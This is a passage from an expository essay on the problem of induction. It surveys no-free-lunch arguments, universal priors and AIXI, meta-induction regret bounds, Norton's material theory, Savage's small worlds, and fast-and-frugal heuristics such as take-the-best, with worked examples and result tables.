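Wolpert argued that even without the equal weighting, there are as many priors that favour method A over method B as the reverse, so anyone who prefers A has to show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this argument just weights priors equally instead of sequences, and that Wolpert has to justify that weighting too. They also doubt that it makes sense to talk of an objective probability that the universe presents one learning problem and not another.

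Their objection seems right, and a comparison with Solomonoff's prior strengthens it. Rathmanner and Hutter also treat strings of equal length as equally likely, but their strings are programs, so equal weights favour simple patterns. Wolpert's strings are outcomes, and weighting those equally makes learning impossible. Treating possibilities equally therefore doesn't settle which list of possibilities to use, as with the traveller's two lists.

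A weaker result holds without equal weighting. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald state it, any method that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. They point out that many standard methods instead take two inputs, the data and a model that somebody has chosen. Relative to the model, cross-validation is provably better than its reverse. But someone still has to supply a suitable model, and an agent in an unfamiliar environment can't learn from the proof which model is suitable.

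### Universal priors that stop an agent from learning

An agent that only predicts sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent that acts may never find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. This considerably weakens the universalist's guarantees. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter designed an ideal agent called AIXI, which uses a universal prior over computable environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some universal priors make this agent behave very badly for as long as it runs.

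Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior, which can be built around any computable policy, even a bad one. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The rest of the weight goes to an ordinary universal mixture, so every computable environment keeps some weight and the prior is still universal.

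Suppose the weights are in the ratio 10 to 1 and the highest possible reward is 1. The agent gives the punishing environment a probability of 10/11, so it expects at most 1/11 from deviating. It follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. While it obeys, its observations never change these probabilities, because both hypotheses predict exactly the same observations. If the policy guesses bits and gets every third one right, the agent gets a third of the available reward, although it could get half by tossing a coin.

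Switching to this dogmatic prior can determine everything an acting agent does, but it would do little harm to a pure predictor. The switch makes every ordinary program effectively about 3.5 bits longer, which would allow the predictor only three or four more mistakes on a computable sequence.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments. Whenever two policies differ, some environment gives full reward to an agent that follows the first and none to an agent that follows the second. The advice to avoid dominated strategies therefore rules out no policy when all computable environments are considered. The traveller could reject the broken umbrella only because she had already excluded worlds that reward people for carrying one.

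These results don't show that every universal prior is bad. Leike and Hutter call the reference computers behind their examples unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to rank computers by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. A dogmatic agent can also do well if it cares only about its next reward, because threats about the distant future then don't affect its choices. In the narrower class of environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, a Bayesian agent does learn to act well if it looks far enough ahead.

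Another remedy is to make the agent explore. One exploring agent eventually achieves the best available reward on average, whichever reference computer its designer chose. But it has to try actions that it thinks are very likely to be disastrous, and if it falls into a trap it can't escape, it can still satisfy the guarantee by getting the best reward available there. Similarly, a driver who occasionally tried the left-hand side of every road could learn which countries drive on the left, but she might be killed doing it.

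### Hypotheses that no formal language contains

Putnam's argument concerns patterns that a computer can generate. In *is induction unformalizable?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2005) asked how a universal prior handles hypotheses outside that range. In his story, aliens offer to sell Earth black boxes that solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program, whether it will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Scientists test a sample box in every way they can think of, and it passes. People want to buy one, but an AI that protects Earth from fraud forbids it. The AI's prior covers only computable universes, so it gives zero probability to the aliens' claim and attributes the box's record to luck.

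Dai thinks people would eventually believe the aliens, so the universal prior doesn't capture what we mean by learning from experience. Basing the prior on computers that contain such a box doesn't help, because that prior gives zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for those computers. Dai then considers a far broader prior that measures the complexity of a hypothesis by its shortest description in formal set theory. This covers all the boxes so far, but it leaves out a device that can tell whether any statement of set theory is true.

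The reason is that, as Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s, a formal language that can express arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, someone could construct a sentence that is true exactly when it isn't. Such a device therefore has no description in the language of set theory, and the prior gives it no weight. The same argument applies to any sufficiently rich formal language. Yet a person can understand the aliens' claim and give it some small credence. Dai left open whether induction can't be formalized, nobody has found the right formalism yet, or our intuition is mistaken.

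Tarski's theorem also causes problems for ordinary hypotheses. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, start from two demands that Putnam made of inductive logic: its language should be rich enough for science, and its probabilities should be accessible to the people who use them. Science needs arithmetic, so suppose an agent gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and less to every falsehood. The agent's probabilities can't be defined in the language of arithmetic, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski showed to be impossible. The paper's weaker system, based on what can be proved, has probabilities that arithmetic can define but no computer can calculate.

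### Doing nearly as well as the best available method

One reply to Dai is that a prior can leave out a hypothesis and still predict as well as people who believe it. The LessWrong post *Solomonoff induction still works if the universe is uncomputable* argues that the programs in Solomonoff's mixture are maps of the world and needn't be the world itself. Sterkenburg's bound supports this reply. "Expect the box's answers to pass whatever test the scientists run" is a computable rule, so the mixture will soon predict about as well as someone who follows it, and the AI in the story has no reason to attribute the box's record to luck. The mixture would still give zero probability to the claim that the box is right about every program, including those that nobody will ever test. Dai's argument therefore counts against the idea that one prior contains every hypothesis, but it does little to show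 that Solomonoff's prior predicts badly.

Schurz builds his answer to Hume on a similar comparison between methods. In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach suggested that although nobody can show that induction will succeed, it might be possible to show that induction succeeds if any method does. Sterkenburg thinks Reichenbach's version failed but finds the idea promising. Schurz applies induction to the methods themselves. His "meta-inductivist" keeps a record of how well each available method has predicted and relies most on those that have done best.

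The mathematics comes from the field of prediction with expert advice, where an "expert" is any source of predictions. In each round the agent sees the experts' predictions, makes its own and then learns the outcome. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) defines the agent's regret as its total loss minus that of a reference scheme, such as the expert that did best overall. The set-up does not require the future to resemble the past. In the version that *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) describes, an adversary chooses each outcome after the agent has made its prediction.

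Copying the current leader doesn't work against an adversary. Suppose one expert always predicts heads and another always predicts tails, and the adversary always picks the opposite of what the leader predicts. After 1,000 rounds the copier has made 1,000 mistakes. Exactly one expert is wrong each round, so the better one has made at most 500.

A weighted average does much better. Suppose the agent has ten methods and 1,000 rounds, and each method gives a probability of rain for the next day. The loss is the gap between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The agent starts with equal weights and predicts the weighted average. After each round it multiplies each method's weight by e^(−r × loss), where r controls how quickly it reacts. A standard proof tracks the sum of the weights, which falls when the agent does badly but can't fall below the weight of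 the best method. The result is:

regret ≤ ln(10)/r + 1,000 × r/8

The first term is the extra loss from not knowing at the start which method is best, and the second is the extra loss from reacting to each round. The best choice of r is about 0.136, which makes each term about 17. The agent's total loss is then at most about 34 more than the best method's, or 0.034 a round. With 10,000 rounds and a suitably smaller r, the bound per round falls to about 0.011. With 1,000 methods and the original 1,000 rounds, it is about 0.059, because the bound depends on the number of methods only through its logarithm.

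For log loss, the guarantee is even stronger. The total regret against any of ten equally weighted methods never exceeds ln 10, or about 2.3, no matter how many rounds there are. This is the bound Sterkenburg gives for Solomonoff's mixture, applied to a pool of methods small enough for a computer to run.

Putnam's argument still applies, since the weighted average is a computable predictor. Someone can build a sequence on which it loses at least 0.5 in every round, or 500 over the whole run. But the regret bound holds on every sequence, so the weighted average can lose that much only if each of the ten methods loses at least 466.

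The no-free-lunch theorems don't contradict the bound either. If every sequence has equal weight, the meta-inductivist averages a loss of 0.5 per round, like every other method. But it stays close to the best method in its pool on every sequence, whereas an agent that always predicts heads falls as far behind as possible when every flip is tails.

The guarantee holds only if the losses have a known limit and the agent can see how every method would have scored, including those it gave little weight. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, studied agents that can consult only some of the methods in each round. Their bound grows by a factor of the square root of the total number of methods divided by the number consulted, so consulting one method in ten roughly triples it. If the agent's actions change later outcomes, as AIXI's do, the score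 of a method it didn't follow doesn't measure how well the agent would have done by following it.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee is only relative to the best method in the pool. If the best of the ten methods has an average loss of 0.45, the meta-inductivist may have 0.484, which is hardly better than answering 0.5 every day. Ten methods that each estimate a single fixed chance of heads will be useless on the alternating coin, and so will any weighted average of them. The pool limits the meta-inductivist in the same way that the hypothesis space limited the agent with two hypotheses about the coin. Sterkenburg's results rule out fixing this by putting every computable predictor in the pool, because the average would no longer be computable.

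Schurz uses the guarantee to defend ordinary induction. Methods that project past regularities into the future have done best so far, so a meta-inductivist should now rely on them. This avoids the circularity Hume objected to, because the proof of the bound doesn't assume that nature is uniform. But the bound covers all the rounds together, so it doesn't answer Hume's question about the next case, such as whether the next loaf of bread will nourish us.

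Suppose a driver spends 990 days in France and then ten in England. Keeping right is the best single rule over the whole period, but it is wrong on ten days, so the guarantee allows her to be wrong on all ten too. The fixed share algorithm, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, partly solves this problem by comparing the agent with a sequence of methods that may switch occasionally. It keeps some weight on methods that have done badly so that they can regain more quickly. The driver would change sides sooner, but only after her current rule had started to fail, and only if keeping left was already one of her methods.

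## The view that facts, not universal rules, license inductive inference

A driver who keeps right in France relies on the fact that French law requires it. If she knows this is why her habit works, she can ask whether England has the same law before she drives off the ferry, and change sides without first driving on the wrong one. The philosopher of science John Norton thinks all inference from experience works like this. According to his material theory of induction, facts about a particular subject make an inference good, and only where those facts hold. He proposed the theory in 2003 and has developed it in two books, *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) and its sequel, *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*.

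### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the form "some As are B, therefore all As are B". The first is that because some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, all do. The second is that because some samples of wax melt at 91°C, all do. The first is so secure that chemistry books report melting points from a few samples, but the second is weak. The difference comes from chemistry. Samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, whereas "wax" names many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. Even the bismuth inference carries some risk, because a few elements, such as sulphur, have several forms with different melting points.

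To save the rule by restricting it to uniform classes of things, someone would have to explain what "uniform" means without mentioning elements, mixtures or anything else from a particular science. Norton thinks they would end up defining a uniform class as one for which the rule works.

Norton (2022), in *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, discusses Marie Curie, who worked for years to isolate a tenth of a gram of radium chloride and from that one sample announced what radium chloride crystals look like in general. She didn't conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris, although that inference would have had the same form. Chemists had established that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic crystal form, but nothing similar about where substances are located.

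He argues that any inductive conclusion rules out some possibilities that the premises leave open, since otherwise the inference would be deductive. Any inductive inference would therefore go wrong in some conceivable circumstances, and whether we are in them is a question of fact. He adds that nobody has found a single fact that could support every inductive inference. John Stuart Mill suggested that the course of nature is uniform, but nature is uniform only in some respects, and a principle that doesn't specify which ones can't support any particular inference.

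Reiss (2019), in *What Are the Drivers of Induction?*, agrees that universal rules of induction have failed, but points out that their failure supports any theory that does without them, not just Norton's. He also thinks scientists rely on more than facts. For example, social scientists often assume that people are rational, although they know this is an idealization. Norton could answer that an inference from an idealization is good only if the idealization is close enough to the truth, but researchers often have to use an idealization before they know whether it is close enough.

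### What comes after 1, 3, 5, 7

Norton also asks how the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 continues. If these are the numbers on the right-hand pages of a book, the next is 9. If they are the first decimal digits of 359/2645, the next is 2. If a lottery machine drew them, every remaining ball is equally likely to come next.

The sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 also appears in Galileo's work on falling bodies, as the ratio of the distances a body falls in successive equal intervals of time. The ratio is the same whatever interval one chooses. If the interval is twice as long, the distances become 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. The only laws of fall whose ratios don't depend on the interval make the total distance proportional to some power of the time, t^p. A body that falls 1 unit in the first interval and 3 in the second has fallen 4 in total, so 2^p = 4 and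 p = 2. Two measurements fix the law because the fact that the ratios don't depend on the interval excludes every other continuation.

A universalist would say that Solomonoff's prior covers all these cases if the agent includes its background observations in the sequence. Norton replies that a Bayesian calculation gives no result without the background facts and adds nothing once they are supplied. The first claim is too strong, since a universal prior assigns probabilities to the continuation of any sequence. But when the sequence has only four numbers, those probabilities depend heavily on the choice of reference computer.

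Norton makes the same complaint about inference to the best explanation, the rule that one should believe whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. He thinks that background facts determine how strong such an inference is, and that calling the hypothesis an explanation adds very little. In *A Material Theory of Abduction*, submitted in May 2026, Aizawa also presents his account as a material theory, but he defends a larger role for explanation. His example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's hypothesis that sodium ions flowing into a nerve fibre start its electrical signal. Aizawa holds that they took the hypothesis's success in explaining their evidence as some reason to believe it.

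### The ball on the dome

Norton's most direct challenge to Bayesians is an example from physics in *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction* (2010). A ball, small enough to treat as a point, is at rest on top of a frictionless dome. If the dome has the right shape, Newton's equations allow the ball to stay there forever, or to stay for any length of time and then slide off in any direction without being pushed. The equations give no probabilities for these futures, so they don't determine how confident someone should be that the ball will move within the next second.

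The obvious approach is to borrow the law for radioactive atoms:

P(moves within time T) = 1 − e^(−T/τ)

This is the only probability law under which the chance of moving in the next second doesn't depend on how long the ball has already waited, and the dome's physics doesn't depend on that wait either. But the law needs a value for τ, which sets how long the wait tends to be. If τ is a tenth of a second, the ball will almost certainly move within a second. If τ is ten seconds, the chance is only about 10 percent. Nothing in the physics favours either value, so a Bayesian who picks one is adding a physical property that the dome doesn't have.

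Norton thinks the right logic for the dome has only three values: necessary, possible and impossible. "The ball will move within ten seconds" and "the ball will move within a hundred seconds" are both simply possible. Unlike in probability theory, the support for separate possibilities doesn't add up.

Subjective Bayesians can choose a value of τ as a personal opinion. Norton answers that if the numbers are only opinions, they don't measure what the evidence supports. Others might use every probability between 0 and 1 at once, much as the traveller puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.7. Norton regards this as giving up the claim that evidential support obeys the rules of probability.

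The example counts against the claim that evidence always supports one particular set of probabilities, but Norton's alternative is of little help to someone who has to act. Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if the ball moves within ten seconds. The agent must buy it or refuse it, and knowing that movement is "possible" doesn't favour either choice. Caticha wanted general rules for this kind of case.

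### Learning the facts first

On this view, a reasoner in a new domain should find out what kind of thing they are dealing with before generalizing about it. Norton describes this as moving the risk from a rule to a fact. It is very hard to judge how reliable "some As are B, therefore all As are B" is in general, but a chemist can investigate whether a substance is an element. The correlation between the tides and the moon's position was some evidence that the moon causes the tides. Newton's theory of gravity made that inference much stronger without adding a new rule of reasoning.

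In some cases the facts remove the remaining risk. Newton showed that if the sun's pull weakens with distance r as 1/r^n, one can calculate n from how fast the long axis of a nearly circular orbit turns. The axes of the planets' orbits stay fixed, so n is 2. This step is deductive because Newton had already taken the risk when he accepted the mechanics he was using.

But a fact that holds in one place can fail in another without warning. In the 1840s astronomers used Newton's theory to infer another planet from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and they found Neptune. Similar reasoning about Mercury's orbit led them to look for a planet closer to the sun, but there isn't one. Norton says that Newton's laws were a proper basis for eighteenth-century predictions because general relativity gives the same results where gravity is weak. Mercury is close enough to the sun for the difference to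 be measurable. The astronomers had learned the local facts as well as anyone could at the time, but they were relying on a theory that was not quite true that close to the sun.

### Hume's problem without universal rules

Norton thinks that Hume's problem of justifying induction arises only for people who believe in universal rules, because such a rule could be justified only by another rule or by itself. We might justify "Some As are B, therefore all As are B" by inference to the best explanation, and justify that by Bayesianism, but Bayesianism would still need a justification. After a few steps we run out of rules. If a rule may justify itself, far too many rules would be justified. For example, the philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a psychic who justifies crystal gazing by looking into his crystal ball and seeing that it works.

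On the material theory, an inference rests on facts, which rest on other inferences, which rest on further facts. For example, physicists reject every design for a perpetual motion machine because energy is conserved. They accept that energy is conserved because of James Joule's measurements of how much heat mechanical work produces, along with results about steam, chemical reactions and electric currents. Each of those results has its own evidence. Anyone who keeps asking for reasons will be led through the evidence of the physical sciences, and Norton thinks that after this, nothing about what justifies induction is left to explain.

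### Where the first inference comes from

John Worrall objected in 2010 that the chain of reasons must contain universal claims, so someone must once have made a first generalization. Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, made a similar objection more precise. He considers everything people knew just before they first learned something by induction. They knew their observations, what followed deductively from them, and perhaps some things knowable without experience. To infer anything beyond this, they needed to know a licensing fact. But all of Norton's examples of such facts, including the uniformity of elements, are things people learned partly by induction.

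In 2003 Norton suggested that the chain might end in brute facts of experience, but he left the matter open. In *A material dissolution of the problem of induction*, Norton (2013) argues instead that the objection depends on a hierarchy in which each claim may rest only on claims closer to observation, and that science has no such hierarchy. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, recounts Norton's comparison of scientific claims to the stones of an arch, which hold one another up, and his example of Venus. Astronomers fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus because Newton's law of gravity implies that planets move in ellipses, and the elliptical orbits of the planets are in turn evidence for Newton's law.

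Scientists in a new field can therefore assume a licensing fact provisionally and see what it lets them infer. They must later find independent support for it or give up the inferences. Norton gives the same reply to the argument by Schurz, the defender of meta-induction, and Paul Thorn that the licensing facts would have to become more and more general without end.

This explains how induction could begin, but a provisional assumption can also appear to gain support when it is false. Suppose the agent watching the alternating coin assumes the flips are independent. This assumption licenses it to estimate the chance of heads from the record of 50 heads in 100 flips. The estimate is an even chance, as expected for an ordinary coin, and ordinary coins give independent flips, so the assumption seems to have gained some support. Norton's theory does better here than conditionalization alone because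 it requires the agent to go back and check for independence. Counting how often one head follows another would be enough to reveal the pattern. But an agent makes many assumptions, and the theory doesn't specify which to check first or how much checking is enough.

Norton expects mistakes of this kind to become apparent eventually. Contradictions reveal that something is wrong, and when two theories compete, evidence for one weakens the other until a single theory remains. This is plausible for a mature science with a lot of varied evidence, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment may have very little.

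### Facts that the agent doesn't know

Skeels argues that Norton wavers between two theories. In one, facts license an inference whether or not anyone knows them. Skeels objects that a defender of universal rules could equally say that a rule is justified wherever the facts suit it. This theory also leaves people without guidance, because someone who can't tell whether the licensing fact holds doesn't know whether to make the inference. In the other theory, people must know the fact, and Kelly's objection applies.

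In *Author's responses* (2020), a reply to Skeels and other critics, Norton rejects the second version as Skeels's invention. He says that his theory is about logic, meaning which claims support which others, and does not have to explain what anyone believes or how they came to believe it. He adds that even if the theory fails to stop Hume's regress, it does no worse than its rivals.

This makes the material theory a standard for judging inferences rather than a procedure for making them, so it is open to some of the same complaints as Solomonoff's prior. Norton's standard is still more useful, because a chemist can find out whether a new substance is an element, whereas nobody can determine how far a practical method's predictions are from Solomonoff's.

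Samir Okasha came close to Norton's view in 2001 but drew a more drastic conclusion. He argued that anyone who follows an inductive rule assumes that the world is arranged in a certain way. Because people should hold such assumptions only provisionally, he concluded that following any fixed rule is less than fully rational. Norton thinks this goes too far, because a rule can be perfectly good within the domain whose facts support it. Kelly thinks Okasha is partly right, because for any inductive rule, there could be a world where people have evidence that the rule is unreliable, and it would be unreasonable for them to keep using it. Kelly considers it an advantage of the material theory that it doesn't require them to do so.

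### Inferring with few local facts

Kelly gives more credence to what he reads in *The Wall Street Journal* than in the *National Enquirer* because of what he knows about the two papers. Everyone agrees that some induction is local in this way, but not that all of it is. The hard cases are those where people know few relevant facts. Kelly cites Marc Lange, who collected examples from astronomy and ecology of scientists who had hardly any theory but noticed a regularity and were right to expect it to hold in further cases.

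In 2015 the philosopher Richard Dawid argued that Norton's theory rules out an inductive inference that seems good. Suppose an observer has watched a thousand copies of the dome, and every ball moved within five seconds. Most people would expect the next ball to do the same. Norton had already said that such a record would be useless to anyone who accepts Newton's physics as the complete account of the dome, just as records of past spins are useless to a gambler at a properly built roulette wheel. Norton was right, but a sensible observer would start to doubt that the account was complete. That doubt would be an inference from the record, and it is hard to find a local fact that licenses it, because Newton's equations allow every ball to move within five seconds.

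William Peden, who is sympathetic to Norton, proposed in 2019 to supplement the theory with a mathematical argument from Donald Williams and David Stove, which relies on the fact that most large samples resemble the population they come from. For example, in at least 95 percent of the possible samples of 2,500 birds from a very large population, the share of black birds is within two percentage points of the share in the whole population, whatever that share is. An observer who has one such sample and knows nothing else about it might therefore be about 95 percent confident that it resembles the population, without knowing anything about birds.

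Norton suspects that the offer would create more problems than it solves. One difficulty is that the observer has to assume her sample is no more likely to be misleading than any other. That assumption would be mistaken if she caught all 2,500 birds on one island, and for Norton random sampling is itself one of the facts that can license the use of probabilities. An agent entering an unfamiliar environment has the same difficulty, because all of its observations come from other places. The driver's 990 days in France are a large sample of days on the road, but that sample could not have included a day in England.

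## The view that a rule is rational only for the environments it fits

Leonard Savage thought people should apply his axioms for expected-utility theory only in a small world, which is roughly a situation whose possibilities an agent can list and think through in advance. The economist Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, quotes him as calling it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory anywhere else. Binmore thinks that most Bayesians since then have ignored the restriction. Some psychologists go further and hold that any rule is rational only in the environments that suit it.

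### Small and large worlds

Savage explained the distinction with two proverbs, which *Making decisions in large worlds* repeats. An agent in a small world can always look before it leaps, but in a large world there are some bridges it can't cross until it comes to them. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives two examples from manufacturing. A company that wants to make cans from as little tin as possible can work out the best design and be sure that no other uses less. A company designing a flight control system for an aircraft can't be sure its design is the best, because nobody can foresee all the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

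Binmore starts by asking why an agent's beliefs should be consistent. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but they keep using both because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. Savage's axioms require consistency but not accuracy, so someone has to explain why consistency is useful.

On Binmore's reading, Savage valued it as a way to test gut feelings. The agent imagines every course of events it might witness and asks what it would believe after each. Some of the answers will probably conflict, so it revises the ones it trusts least until they are all consistent. A single prior will then reproduce all the answers through Bayes' rule, so the agent doesn't need to remember them separately. Most Bayesians work in reverse, starting with a prior and accepting whatever beliefs the rule produces.

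Savage's procedure could have helped the agent that had only two hypotheses about the alternating coin. If the agent had asked itself what it would believe after thirty strictly alternating flips, it might have noticed that its prior gave a silly answer. But it would have had to think of that sequence out of about a billion possible ones.

In a large world the agent can't finish the procedure, so it never examines some of the possibilities. Binmore thinks that if one of these comes true, the agent should think again and may reasonably reach beliefs that conflict with its earlier ones, because its old prior never reflected a considered judgement about that case. Examining more possibilities beforehand helps only up to a point. As Binmore says, nobody would argue that Isaac Newton should have explored the possibility that speeds close to the speed of light don't add up in the usual way.

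He compares Bayesian decision theory to Euclid's geometry, which works for builders but fails for navigators. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees, as nearly as anyone can measure, but those of a triangle that covers much of the globe add up to more.

A universalist could reply that Solomonoff's prior already covers every computable course of events, so every computable world would be a small world for an agent that could calculate it. But no real agent can calculate the prior, and Binmore asks what real agents have reason to do. He doesn't object to statisticians who choose a prior because similar priors have worked on similar problems, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't know which earlier problems are similar.

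It can also be hard to tell from outside whether a world is small. In a well-known experiment, an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion. Binmore and two colleagues found very little ambiguity aversion when they made the draw hard to tamper with. The urn looks like a small world to the experimenter, but a participant who suspects a trick also has to think about what the experimenter might be doing.

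### Judging a rule by its results

Binmore wants large worlds classified so that people can fit a decision theory to each kind. The psychologists Peter Todd and Gerd Gigerenzer have done something similar with heuristics, or simple rules of thumb. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (2000), they call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of an environment. This resembles Norton's view that facts about a subject make an inference good. But Todd and Gigerenzer measure the fit by testing how accurate a heuristic is, how fast it works and how little information it needs.

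One of their examples is a set of three questions for deciding whether a heart attack patient is at high risk. If his systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, he is at high risk. Otherwise, if he is under 62.5 years old, he is at low risk. If he is older, he is at high risk only if he has sinus tachycardia, a type of fast heartbeat. These questions sorted patients more accurately than some much more complex statistical methods.

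Todd and Gigerenzer don't require a heuristic's answers to be consistent with one another. *Made to Measure*, by Seth Bullock and Todd, adds that even average accuracy can be a poor guide. Suppose students want advice on which of two job offers to accept. One professor gives the right answer for 80 percent of all possible pairs of universities, and another for only 70 percent. The students should still ask the second if the first is wrong about the choices that come up most often or have the most serious consequences.

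### Take-the-best

The most studied of these heuristics, take-the-best, predicts which of two things scores higher on some measure. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, describe how it works. If the agent has heard of only one of the two, and familiar things tend to score higher, it picks the familiar one. Otherwise it goes through a list of yes-or-no cues, starting with the most reliable. The reliability, or validity, of a cue is the share of right answers it has given in cases where it favoured one side:

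validity = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

As soon as a cue favours one side, the agent picks that side and ignores the remaining cues. If no cue does, it guesses.

For example, someone might want to know which of two American cities has more homeless people per million inhabitants. The table shows four cities from a 1987 data set and lists the most valid cue first.

| Cue | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
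|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | yes | no | yes | no |
| Low vacancy rate | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Warm climate | yes | no | yes | yes |
| High unemployment | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| High poverty | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Little public housing | yes | yes | no | no |
| Homeless per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

Take-the-best correctly picks Los Angeles over Chicago using only the first cue, rent control. Chicago and New Orleans both lack rent control, so it uses the vacancy rate next and correctly picks Chicago. Its only mistake among the six possible pairs is picking New York over Chicago, because New York has rent control.

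Gigerenzer and two colleagues tested the heuristic on twenty data sets, on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. Each data set had 11 to 395 items and 3 to 19 cues. In the homelessness test, they picked half of the 50 cities at random, used them to rank the cues, and tested the ranking on the other half.

Take-the-best had three competitors. Multiple regression weights the cues to best fit the known cases. Dawes's rule counts the cues for and against each option. Minimalist works like take-the-best but tries the cues in random order. The table gives the averages over all twenty data sets. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

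| Method | Correct on new cases | Correct on known cases | Average number of cues used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 71% | 75% | 2.4 |
| Dawes's rule | 69% | 73% | 7.7 |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 77% | 7.7 |
| Minimalist | 65% | 69% | 2.2 |

Regression was most accurate on the cases it was fitted to, but it lost nine percentage points on new ones, while each of the other methods lost four. Minimalist can even rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which violates an axiom of expected utility theory, yet it came within three points of regression on the new cases.

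A Bayesian network that estimated how the cues depend on one another was slightly more accurate than take-the-best on new cases, by no more than three points on average, but it took days of computing time. The results show that a simple rule can beat some optimizing methods and come close to others while using a third of the information.

Mathematicians can partly explain when this happens. If each cue should get more weight than all the later ones combined, as with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the later cues can never reverse the choice made using the first cue that differs between the options. In such an environment, no method that adds up weighted cues can do better than take-the-best. Four of the twenty data sets had this structure. When there are many useful cues of similar weight, Dawes's rule does better.

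### Why flexible methods fit noise

Regression loses accuracy on new cases because of overfitting. Any set of known cases contains chance variation as well as real patterns, and a method that can adjust to many details will also adjust to the chance variation. Suppose a baker opens five days a week and wants to predict sales. The true averages for the five weekdays typically differ from the overall average by 5 loaves, and sales on a given day vary around that weekday's average by about 20 loaves. The baker could use a separate average for each weekday or one average for the whole week.

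With four weeks of records, each weekday average uses four days, so its expected squared error is 20²/4, or 100. The overall average uses twenty days, so chance adds 20²/20, or 20. Ignoring the differences between weekdays adds 5², or 25, for a total of 45. The overall average is the better forecast, even though the baker knows that the weekdays differ. The weekday averages become better after about 13 weeks, and the baker should then switch to them. After a year of records, their error is about 8, compared with about 27 for the overall average.

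In statistics, bias is the error from ignoring real differences, and variance is the error from chance variation in the records. *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, by Henry Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), argues that these two kinds of error explain why heuristics aren't just second-best methods that give up accuracy to save effort.

A test on German cities shows the same effect. It used 83 cities and nine cues for predicting which of two cities had more people. Of the 362,880 possible orders of the cues, the one that worked best on half of the cities did worse on the other half than ranking the cues by validity. With so many orders to choose from, some will do well on the first half partly by luck.

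Investors have a larger version of this problem. In standard portfolio theory, an investor estimates the average return of each asset and how the returns vary together, then calculates the best mix. With 25 assets, this takes 350 estimates, while putting the same amount into each asset takes none. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal weights with 14 optimizing models on seven data sets. None of the models did consistently better on new data, whether measured by return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead, or the amount of trading needed.

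DeMiguel and colleagues calculated from US stock market data that the standard model and its extensions would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weights with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Few companies last that long. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and concluded that equal weights are still hard to beat. Other researchers have beaten them by using better estimates of how returns vary, so the heuristic's success also depends on which optimizing method it is compared with.

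### Ignoring base rates when the world changes

A base rate is how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case. Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet (2012), in *Rethinking Rationality*, describe an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people estimated the chance that a man called Dick was an engineer. Some people were told that he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others were told that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. His description contained nothing relevant to his job, so the answers should have matched the base rates of 30 and 70 percent. The median answer was 50 percent in both cases.

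Gigerenzer suggested a case where ignoring the base rate seems sensible. A parent is deciding whether a child should play by the river or in the forest. Nobody has seen a crocodile in the river for years, but yesterday one attacked someone there. The old base rate may no longer hold, so the parent should give more weight to the attack.

Todd and Goodie, in *Testing the Ecological Rationality of Base Rate Neglect*, simulated environments of this kind. In each lifetime, a simulated organism made 10,000 predictions, each time seeing one of two cues and predicting which of two events would follow. The base rate of the events and the accuracy of the cues each changed to a new random value at a fixed interval, from every 10 events to every 5,000. Combining the intervals gave 36 environments, and each strategy ran for 50 lifetimes in each environment.

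The Bayesian strategy combined base rates and cue accuracy, both estimated from a memory that gradually faded. Other strategies used only one of these, or used the cues with a small adjustment for base rates. The last strategy was a simple neural network.

| Strategy | All environments | Base rates change much faster | Cue accuracy changes much faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 73% | 74% | 74% |
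| Cues with small adjustment | 69% | 73% | 66% |
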